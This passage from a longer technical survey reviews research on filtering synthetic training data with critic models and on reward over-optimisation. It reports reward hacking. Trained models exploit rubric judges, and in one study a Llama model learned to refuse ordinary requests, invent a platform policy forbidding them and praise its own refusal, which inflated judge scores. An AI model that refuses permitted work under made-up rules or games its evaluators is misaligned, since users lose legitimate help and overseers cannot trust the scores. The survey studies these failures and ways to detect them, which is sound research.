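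In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) built a newer dataset by filtering complete requests and responses, which is closer to what a critic does. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched them to web pages. A 3-billion-parameter model filled in each template from a matching page and answered the resulting query mostly with excerpts from the page. Flow Judge, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, scored every pair from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (answers the query without vague or repetitive content), and the researchers kept those that scored 4 or more. The published dataset has more than a billion pairs.

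Patel and colleagues also trained models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch with and without this last filter, again on equal numbers of tokens.

| Measure | 23 billion tokens, unfiltered | 23 billion, filtered | 300 billion, unfiltered | 300 billion, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval, mostly academic questions | 30.1% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| MixEval, hard questions | 20.2% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
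| MT-Bench-101, out of 10 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| AlpacaEval win rate against the other version | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 61.4% |

Filtering clearly helped with open-ended requests in the larger run but did little for factual questions. In the smaller run, the filtered model lost to the unfiltered one slightly more often than it won. But it did better than the unfiltered model against both rival models, so the head-to-head loss may be noise. The pages were the same with or without the filter, which could explain why factual knowledge hardly changed.

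### Scoring usefulness instead of quality

Even a well-written example teaches a model little if the model could already have written it. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse et al., 2026) therefore selects questions by comparing a weak model with a strong one. An agent has a model write a question about a computer science paper, along with a rubric. Qwen3.5-4B (the model to be trained) and a model about 100 times larger each answer the question three times, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 1. The agent accepts the question only if the large model averages at least 0.65, the small one averages less than 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.2. Otherwise it asks for a new question and explains what was wrong with the last one.

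Questions written in a single pass with CoT-Self-Instruct were mostly too easy. The small model averaged 0.68 and the large one 0.70. A filter that selects requests with high-scoring responses would have kept these questions, although they left the small model little to learn from the large one. Kulikov and colleagues then trained the small model by reinforcement learning on 1,300 questions of each kind.

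| Training questions | Score on single-pass questions | Score on accepted questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Single-pass | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Accepted by the agent | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The accepted questions were better training data even for the easier test. Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. In law, by contrast, the single-pass questions were too hard. The small model averaged only 0.16 on them, often scoring zero, and the questions the agent accepted were easier. The right difficulty therefore depends on both the subject and the model being trained, and a critic that reads only the request and the response has no information about that model.

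Other methods estimate usefulness from the training process itself. The gradient of an example is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's parameters. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, present GradFiltering, which trains five sets of added parameters on GPT-2 and records the size of every example's gradient in each of two epochs. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the score of example i is:

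$$u_i = \frac{G_i^{(1)} - G_i^{(2)}}{G_i^{(1)}} \cdot \frac{1}{V_i^{(2)}}$$

G is the average size of the gradient in the first or second epoch, and V is the variance across the five sets in the second epoch. Suppose an example's gradient shrinks from 10 to 6, a relative drop of 0.4. With a variance of 0.5 the example scores 0.8, and with a variance of 2 it scores 0.2. The method gives higher scores to examples that the model learns quickly and consistently.

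Yuan and colleagues selected 5% to 15% of two sets of 52,000 examples and used them to fine-tune Llama 2 models. In 19 of 24 settings, prompted judges rated these models as good as or better than models trained on data chosen at random or by an earlier filter. Human annotators compared models trained on the selected 10% with models trained on everything. The models trained on less data won 44 comparisons, tied 19 and lost 37 on one dataset, and won 49, tied 8 and lost 43 on the other. Those margins are too small to show that the selected data was better, but it matched the full set with a tenth of the examples.

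GradFiltering uses only the size of each gradient. Yuan and colleagues warn that it may undervalue examples of rare behaviour. A quickly learned example could also just be easy or contain a predictable mistake.

FROST, a method from Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, uses the direction as well. During training, it multiplies the gradient of each synthetic example by a running average of gradients from real data:

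$$u_i = \bar{g}_{\text{real}} \cdot g_i$$

A positive score means a small training step on the synthetic example should also reduce the model's error on real data. FROST averages these scores over each batch of synthetic examples and compares the average with those of recent batches. It keeps every example in batches with moderate averages and removes the more extreme examples from the other batches.

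The researchers tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that turns questions into database queries, using 8,659 human-labelled examples and 34,636 synthetic ones.

| Training data | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Human-labelled only | 57.1% |
| With all synthetic examples | 64.8% |
| With 20.4% of synthetic examples dropped at random | 64.1% |
| With 20.4% dropped by FROST | 65.7% |

Adding synthetic data improved results by 7.7 points, and filtering it added another 0.9. Filtering mattered more when the synthetic data was harmful. In a system for ranking advertisements, adding all the synthetic data made prediction error 0.211% higher than training on real data alone. When FROST removed 36% of the synthetic data, error was 0.096% lower than with real data alone. Removing 70% at random still left error 0.023% higher.

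A filter that always keeps the highest-scoring data can fail to select the best training data, even when the score is meant to measure usefulness. In an image-recognition test, researchers trained copies of the same partly trained model on batches from different score ranges. The highest-scoring batches improved accuracy faster at first, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.2% with those batches and 59.9% with moderate-scoring ones.

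For school letters, the real data would have to be letters that people had written or approved. FROST would then give higher scores to synthetic letters that move the student model towards those examples, and an excellent letter in an unfamiliar style could still score low.

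## Whether filtering lets a small model match a larger one

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o at writing after training on data their critic had filtered. They take this as evidence that the critic can recognise good training examples, but the filtering may have contributed little to the model's higher score.

A student like this can improve because it imitates a much better writer, which will probably help whichever of the teacher's responses it learns from. It can also improve because the filter kept better responses than it discarded. Its score can also rise because the evaluator rewards the same features as the filter. For example, if a critic gives an extra point to any letter that opens with an apology, it will keep those letters, the student will learn to open with an apology, and the critic will score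 the student's letters a point higher, even if parents see no improvement.

### Controls that isolate the filter

To separate the filter from the teacher, a developer needs two more students, one trained on the whole pool and one on a random subset as large as the filtered set. If S is a student's score, the total gain is then:

$$S_{\text{filtered}} - S_{\text{before}} = (S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{before}}) + (S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{all}}) + (S_{\text{filtered}} - S_{\text{random}})$$

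The brackets measure, in order, the effect of the teacher's data, of a smaller training set and of the choice of examples.

Suppose a model scores 7.0 after training on all the data, 6.7 after training on a random half, and 7.1 after training on the filtered half. The filtered half beats the full set by only 0.1, but it beats the random half by 0.4. Choosing good examples therefore added 0.4, of which 0.3 made up for the smaller training set. If training on the random half had also given 7.0, choosing good examples would have added only 0.1. The developer needs the random-half result to tell these cases apart.

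Correcting for a biased evaluator requires a judge that was not used in the filtering; training more student models does not remove the evaluator's bias. Human raters are better than a second model, which may share the critic's biases.

### WritingBench's students

For the filtering experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 60 Chinese and 60 English requests for each of WritingBench's 100 subdomains, 24,000 in total. DeepSeek-R1 answered them all, and the critic kept the top half of the 240 responses in each subdomain. Each response answered a different request, so the filter also selected among requests and may have favoured easy ones. Wu and colleagues then trained two small models on the remaining 12,000 examples for five epochs, and the critic scored the results.

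| Model | Score in the NeurIPS version |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 7.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on filtered data | 7.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on filtered data | 7.39 |
| GPT-4o | 6.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before | 5.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 4.42 |

The Qwen student closed 87% of the gap to its teacher, and the Llama student closed 91%. Both ranked above models about ten times their size.

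About 57% of Llama's gain came from Chinese requests, which make up 445 of the benchmark's 1,000. Its score rose from 3.7 to 7.5 on these and from 5.0 to 7.3 on English requests. Llama was presumably learning to write competent long texts in Chinese, and it could have learned this from almost any sample of DeepSeek-R1's responses.

The earlier version of the paper includes students trained on all 24,000 examples. It uses a different critic and a different set of requests, so its scores can be compared only with one another. It also tests the students on LongBench-Write, which has its own fixed criteria.

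| Model | WritingBench, earlier version | LongBench-Write |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 4.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before | 7.43 | 4.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, all data | 8.46 | 4.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, filtered data | 8.49 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 6.35 | 3.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all data | 8.45 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, filtered data | 8.49 | 4.65 |

Training on all of the teacher's data, without filtering, produced 97% of the Qwen student's improvement on WritingBench and 98% of the Llama student's. In this version, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on the unfiltered data also scored well above ChatGPT-4o-latest, which got 8.16.

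Wu and colleagues stress that the filtered students outperformed the unfiltered ones, but the margins were 0.03 and 0.04 on a ten-point scale, and they give no measure of random variation for these scores. In the later version, three samples from the filtered Qwen student had a standard deviation of 0.058. The later version's critic used a different scale, but this figure suggests that the original margins are too small to interpret. The critic that selected the training data also produced the scores behind those margins, which probably exaggerated the filter's advantage. On LongBench-Write, the advantage was 0.01 for Qwen and zero for Llama.

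The filter had little room to improve the student. The unfiltered Qwen student was already within 0.09 of its teacher, and a student that learns by imitation may struggle to improve much beyond that. The critic also had the harder task of ranking responses from a single teacher.

The filtered students also needed only half the examples, which cut training from about 940 updates to 470 at five epochs and 128 examples per update. This saving is a benefit of the critic only if a random half would have done worse, and the ablation has no student trained on a random half. If a random half would have done just as well, a developer could generate only 12,000 responses with DeepSeek-R1, which would save half of the teacher's work and all 120,000 of the critic's scorings.

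### The same student on other tests

Zhao and colleagues compared their model, Writer-R1, with the filtered Qwen student, which they call WritingBench-7B. Their main table gives WritingBench-7B a score of 0.744 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is not a new measurement, since all 13 figures in that row are the ones in WritingBench's NeurIPS version divided by ten.

The table also mixes the two versions of WritingBench. Its scores for Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Large come from the earlier version, and the row labelled Qwen-2.5-72B contains that version's scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with an overall score of 0.743. In the NeurIPS version, the filtered student beat Qwen-2.5-72B by a full point, but the mislabelled row could make the student appear to tie with that model, which is ten times its size.

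Elsewhere, the paper does retest the student, using three general-purpose models to score its responses to WritingBench's requests. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, also scored the student's responses on HelloBench. The table compares the student with two newer models that had no extra training in writing.

| Requests | Scorer | Filtered student | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.573 |
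| WritingBench | GLM-5.1 | 0.538 | 0.479 | 0.524 |
| WritingBench | Kimi-K2 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.568 |
| HelloBench | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.682 |

On WritingBench, all three judges ranked the filtered student above both newer models, as the critic had. The student's high score there therefore reflects more than the critic's scoring preferences.

On HelloBench, the student fell behind both, even though this judge had preferred it on WritingBench. It still did better than Qwen3-8B at completing texts (0.655 to 0.649) and at open-ended writing tasks (0.722 to 0.709), but it did clearly worse on summaries and dialogue. The likely reason is that its training requests closely resembled WritingBench's, so it had practised the kind of request on which Wu and colleagues tested it. GPT-4o had not, which makes the student's WritingBench result against it less impressive.

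None of these retests includes GPT-4o, the unfiltered student or Qwen-2.5-7B before training. The evidence that the filtered student writes better than GPT-4o still comes only from the critic that filtered the student's training data.

### A 4-billion-parameter model above Kimi-K2

Writer-R1 offers a more extreme version of the claim. WritingBench's critic gave its 4-billion-parameter model 0.863 and Kimi-K2, a far larger general-purpose model, 0.859.

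This critic was not used to train Writer-R1, so one of the objections to WritingBench's experiment does not apply here. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write five responses to each of 15,000 requests and score them against the request's rubric, then kept the highest-scoring response to each. They trained the student on these responses with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more requests.

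| Model | Score from WritingBench's critic |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.681 |
| After fine-tuning without rubrics | 0.725 |
| After fine-tuning with rubrics | 0.816 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher | 0.788 |

The student outperformed its teacher, but only with a rubric in the prompt. Fine-tuning without rubrics brought only a quarter of the total gain, and adding the rubrics brought another half. The rubrics were used to choose the training responses and also appeared in the student's prompt. Isolating the effect of selection would have required a student that had the same rubrics but trained on a random one of the five responses.

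Four experts and four language models then scored the responses using WritingBench's criteria. The experts did not know which model had written each response. The table omits scores from the fourth language model, Qwen3-235B, which also scored Writer-R1-4B higher than LongWriter-Zero-32B, a larger model trained for writing.

| Scorer | Qwen3-4B | Writer-R1-4B | LongWriter-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
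| WritingBench's critic | 0.681 | 0.863 | 0.802 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.523 | 0.721 | 0.703 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.479 | 0.598 | 0.606 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.521 | 0.720 | 0.665 |
| Four experts, average | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.684 |

Every scorer, including the human experts, found a large improvement over Qwen3-4B. This is much better evidence than WritingBench has for its own student models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Writer-R1 came first with every scorer, and the experts gave it 0.741.

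The ranking against larger models is less certain. WritingBench's critic scored Writer-R1-4B 0.061 higher than LongWriter-Zero-32B, a bigger lead than any other scorer in the table gave it, and GLM-5.1 ranked LongWriter-Zero-32B higher. Writer-R1-4B's lead over Kimi-K2 was only about one-fifteenth as large, and no other scorer has compared the two because Kimi-K2 took part in the wider evaluation only as a judge.

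Writer-R1 also received a rubric with each request, written by a separate 4-billion-parameter model, while Kimi-K2 received only the request. Rubrics can help large models too. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score rose from 0.796 to 0.864 when it revised its drafts using rubrics from the same 4-billion-parameter model, and Kimi-K2 also improved by revising against a rubric. Both large models had more help than Writer-R1 in these tests because they revised several times, while Writer-R1 wrote each text once. I still expect Kimi-K2 would score higher than Writer-R1 if both had the rubric.

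### A filter that made a clear difference

The best evidence for filtering comes from a much simpler task. West and colleagues had GPT-3 write everyday inferences, such as "someone who starts running will get in shape," and trained GPT-2 XL, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, on the ones their critic accepted. People judged the results on 1,000 test inputs.

| Model | Training examples | Acceptable training examples | Acceptable inferences by the model |
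|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before | – | – | 45.1% |
| GPT-3, the teacher | – | – | 73.3% |
| Student, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Student, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Student, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Student, human-written data | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |

The teacher's data again accounted for most of the gain, raising the share of acceptable inferences by 33.3 points. Strict filtering added another 9.1 points, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 inputs. About half of the improvement in the training data carried over to the student.

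This comparison also lacks a random subset, but that matters less than it does for WritingBench. The strictly filtered student beat the unfiltered one with 38% of the examples and, since both trained for one epoch, 38% of the training. A random 38% is unlikely to have beaten the full set, so the selection probably mattered.

The pool contained about 5.1 million acceptable statements and 1.4 million others. The critic's strict filter kept roughly 47% of the acceptable statements and 6% of the others. Although it discarded more than half of the acceptable statements, GPT-3 had written so many that enough remained to train the student. The share of statements that have few words in common with one another, which the paper uses to measure variety, rose from 68% to 80%.

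People labelled the critic's training examples and also judged the student models, so the filter and the evaluation shared a standard. This overlap is not a problem because the researchers wanted the students to satisfy human judgment, though it would be if the standard were a model's preferences.

West and colleagues call the student 100 times smaller than its teacher, which slightly overstates the difference because the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote only the events, such as "X starts running". Running it about 12 million times to write the inferences would have cost too much, so a smaller version called Curie wrote them. The unfiltered student still beat this teacher by 5 points. The researchers suggest this was partly because it specialised in one task. Outperforming a general model at writing one-line inferences is a much smaller achievement than matching GPT-4o across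 100 kinds of writing with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Filtering against a random subset

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, ran the control that WritingBench's ablation lacks. Their starting data was Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They prompted ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters separately on this subset, the full set and a random subset of about 9,000 examples.

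GPT-4 compared the models' answers on four sets of instructions. It rated answers from the models trained on filtered data above those from the models trained on the full dataset or the random subset. Four standard benchmarks provide a check that doesn't rely on a judge model.

| Test | 7B, random | 7B, filtered | 7B, all | 13B, random | 13B, filtered | 13B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
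| DROP, reading | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval, coding | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The filtered subset beat the random one in all eight comparisons, so ChatGPT's scores clearly contained useful information. Most of the margins were small, though: on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the filtered models led the random ones by one problem at each size. Compared with models trained on the full set, the filtered models did slightly better on three tests but scored about two points lower on MMLU, perhaps because they had trained on a narrower range of facts.

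Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models' answers to 160 instructions. By majority vote, the filtered model beat the model trained on everything on 63 instructions, tied on 64 and lost on 33. That margin is unlikely to be due to chance. The human judgments matter because ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from the same company and may share preferences. The human study didn't include the model trained on the random subset.

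It is less clear what the filter removed. About 39,000 of Alpaca's examples, or three-quarters, scored at least 4 out of 5, although Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the dataset is of low quality. When they removed just the examples below 4, the model improved on only two of the four instruction sets. The clear gain came only after they also removed some 30,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated fairly accurate. If bad answers had been the whole problem, removing the worst quarter should have helped more. The top-scoring examples may also have been longer, or on topics that suit GPT-4's comparisons.

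The paper reports that the 13-billion-parameter model reached 90% of its teacher's capacity, meaning the ratio of their scores from GPT-4 on a ten-point scale. By that measure, a model that averages 7.2 has 90% of the capacity of one that averages 8.0, even if it loses nearly every comparison. In the earlier version of WritingBench, the Qwen model would have had 87% of the capacity of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, before learning anything from it.

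Filtering also helped with human-written data. ChatGPT scored 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, and 2,996 were selected based on those scores. The 13-billion-parameter model did better on all four benchmarks when trained on these than when trained on the full set or a random 3,000.

### When a filter is worth its cost

Filtering helped most where the teacher made many mistakes that a scorer could recognise. In West and colleagues' pool, more than a fifth of the inferences were unacceptable, and some contradicted themselves, such as the inference that a person who can't find his shirt is wearing it. Alpaca's responses came from a 2022 model, and ChatGPT rated their accuracy. Filtering also brought clear gains for synthetic maths questions and advertising data, which had errors to remove. DeepSeek-R1's essays and letters probably contain fewer plain errors,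 and critics are worst at judging the differences that remain.

The size of the training set also matters. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly student models stop improving as the amount of synthetic data grows. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations with two candidate responses for the last turn, and Qwen3-32B voted 32 times on which was better. The researchers then trained three student models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then to prefer them to the rejected ones. A separate judge compared the students' answers with reference answers.

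Most of the improvement in helpfulness came within the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data ($300 buys roughly 29,000 pairs). For summaries, most of the improvement came within the first $100, or about 5,000 pairs. With more data, the student models levelled off or got worse. At $1,000, one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

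This was preference training, not a test of filtering, but it suggests why WritingBench's students did as well with half the data. If 12,000 examples were enough for the student to learn most of what it could from DeepSeek-R1's responses, discarding the other 12,000 would do no harm, however the researchers chose which to discard. Filtering is more likely to make a difference when a developer can train on only a few thousand examples. Chen and colleagues' model trained on about 6,000 selected examples matched the one trained on all 52,000.

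Training on a very small set can make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human-labelled summaries, its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 examples and didn't recover until about 6,000. They suggest that a little training can damage a skill the model already has. A filter that keeps only a few hundred texts could cause the same damage in small models that write reasonably well before training.

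The money for scoring has to come from somewhere too, and in this study it dwarfed the cost of writing.

| Cost | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the conversations and responses | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging them, 32 votes per pair | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Judging them, one vote per pair (estimate) | $33 | $66 |

Even a single vote per pair would have cost two to five times as much as the writing. A trained critic would be cheaper, and with an expensive teacher such as DeepSeek-R1, filtering would cost less relative to the writing. But a developer with a cheap teacher should compare the filtered set with what the same money would buy in extra unfiltered responses or in responses from a better teacher. Extra responses help little once the student's performance has levelled off. Banerjee and colleagues think data quality limited their student. If so, a better teacher or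 a good filter would be more promising than extra responses.

For the school letters, a developer could test the filter by training one small model on the half of the data the filter kept and another on a random half, then asking parents which model's letters they prefer. If parents chose the first model's letters 60% of the time, about 190 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Detecting a 55% preference with the same probability would take about 780.

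## What the filter cannot see and how students exploit the critic

Asking parents matters because a critic's scores can keep rising after the letters have stopped improving. This is over-optimisation, which happens when a developer selects or trains so heavily against a scorer that its mistakes begin to determine the results. Even without such pressure, an evaluator may share the teacher's preferences, or the training data may carry a trait that no criterion covers.

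### Selecting harder on the critic's errors

A filter keeps both good responses and responses the critic overrates. Suppose a critic overrates letters that end with a bulleted summary. If it chooses between two drafts, the better letter will often still win, but among 256 drafts, several are likely to be decent letters with the summary, and one of those will probably outscore the best letter.

Researchers measure this pressure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a filter keeps everything and grows as the selected responses become less typical of the teacher. To calculate it for best-of-n selection, rank the teacher's possible responses by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. The best of n responses has the probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is:

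$$D_{\text{best of }n} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For a filter that keeps the top share p, the divergence is ln(1/p).

| Selection rule | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.19 |
| Best of 4 | 0.64 |
| Top half | 0.69 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 |
| Top tenth | 2.30 |
| Best of 256 | 4.55 |

By this measure, best-of-n selects more strongly than keeping the top half once n reaches 5. (If scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-n already raises the average score more at n = 3.) Reinforcement learning can go much further than either, because the model writes new responses after every update. A feature that the critic overrates becomes more common at each step, and the model can develop features that its original responses hardly ever had.

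Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality under this pressure. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model of 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised a language model against those. With best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed this curve:

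$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D}$$

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If quality peaked at the best of 6, the gain would be gone by about the best of 125. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

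Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If they were the only problem, the share of any score advantage that reflected real quality would be r², the square of the correlation between score and quality. With the guesses used earlier for WritingBench's critic, that is 74% in a mixed pool and 24% among one teacher's responses. Quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never drop. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep giving them higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

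Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping early. Removing the reward model does not solve the problem either, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in models trained directly on preference pairs.

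Filtering a teacher's responses once and keeping half applies only mild pressure by comparison. The pressure grows if the developer then filters the student's own responses, retrains the student on those that pass, and repeats the cycle.

### What models learn from rubric scores

Splitting quality into criteria doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to score its answers. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge, weighted by importance, were rejected by all three models in a panel that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

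| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of the apparent progress under the weaker judge was false. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the false passes, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea instead of the exact one. Limiting each criterion to one requirement should prevent some of the passes for partly met criteria.

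The rubrics were also incomplete, which a stronger judge could not fix. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric for the pool letter that checks for dates, explanations and an apology would have the same gap, because a rambling letter could get full marks.

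In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied critics more like WritingBench's, trained to reproduce a larger model's scores. The critics were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses from 0 to 9. Some critics gave a score immediately, while others learned to reason first. The researchers then used each critic to train other models by reinforcement learning and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

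Every critic that scored without reasoning led to over-optimisation. Most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their critic, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them rose and then fell. Larger critics delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter critic a rubric for each request raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 87.8 to 89.7 (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100), but the model trained on its scores still exploited it.

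A Llama 3.1 8B model still exploited critics that reasoned first. GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising too, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the responses. The model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. When a user asked for 350 words on personal habits, it replied that the platform didn't allow essays. It used this strategy consistently in more than 100 examples the researchers inspected.

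The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the Llama model scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. Describing the pattern in GPT-OSS-120B's prompt didn't stop the trick from working on that model. The two other models that Liu and colleagues trained scored lower on Arena-Hard, so this outcome isn't inevitable. But the Llama result shows why the human ratings of Writer-R1 are better evidence than its high critic scores.

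A single round of filtering can't teach a student to exploit the critic this way unless the teacher's responses already do so. This protection is weaker if the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning against similar judges, because its responses may already contain features that such judges overrate.

### Remedies and checks for over-optimisation

Better critics help, but they use more compute at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that uses less. Their method ignores a random share of the criteria at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. It scores all responses to the same request on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

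They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, score Qwen's answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the score Claude gave on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. The table shows the peak of Claude's scores and their average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
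|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, while both models trained with dropout had fallen to about 53% by step 600. Early stopping is therefore the better remedy when the developer can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current responses, but the late medical score was then 27.0%, lower than with no remedy at all.

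Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four training runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because the rubric defines what the model is learning.

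Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins. Tkachenko and colleagues also remove criteria that evasive or weak answers can satisfy. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on their rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the best rival method.

A criterion can also be too coarse. In one medical training run in *RuACT* (2026), every sampled response passed on 35.7% of the criteria, so those criteria gave the model nothing to learn from. In a separate test, a judge with a finer scale found some difference in quality in 71% of such cases. The method splits these criteria into smaller ones that some current responses fail. In a filter, the same change would help the critic tell two good letters apart, but it would also give the critic more chances to make mistakes.

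A judge that took no part in selection or training will reveal many cases of over-optimisation. If the critic's score rises while the other judge's falls, the developer should stop. Both scores can rise for the wrong reason, as they did with the Llama model, so people also need to read the responses. If 5% of a student's letters contain a trick, reading 60 at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% do, the same chance requires reading about 300. People should also read the highest-scoring letters, because a successful trick should be most common there.

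### Judges that favour related students

A judge can overrate a student even if nobody used its scores in training. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied judges related to the teacher. A student trained on GPT-4o's responses picks up some of GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o may then favour that style when it judges the student.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged the students in pairs. Let W(A, B) be the share of comparisons that A's student wins when model B is the judge. The bias in favour of A's student is:

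$$b_A = \frac{W(A,A) - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A}, \qquad \bar{W}_A = \frac{W(A,A) + W(A,B)}{2}$$

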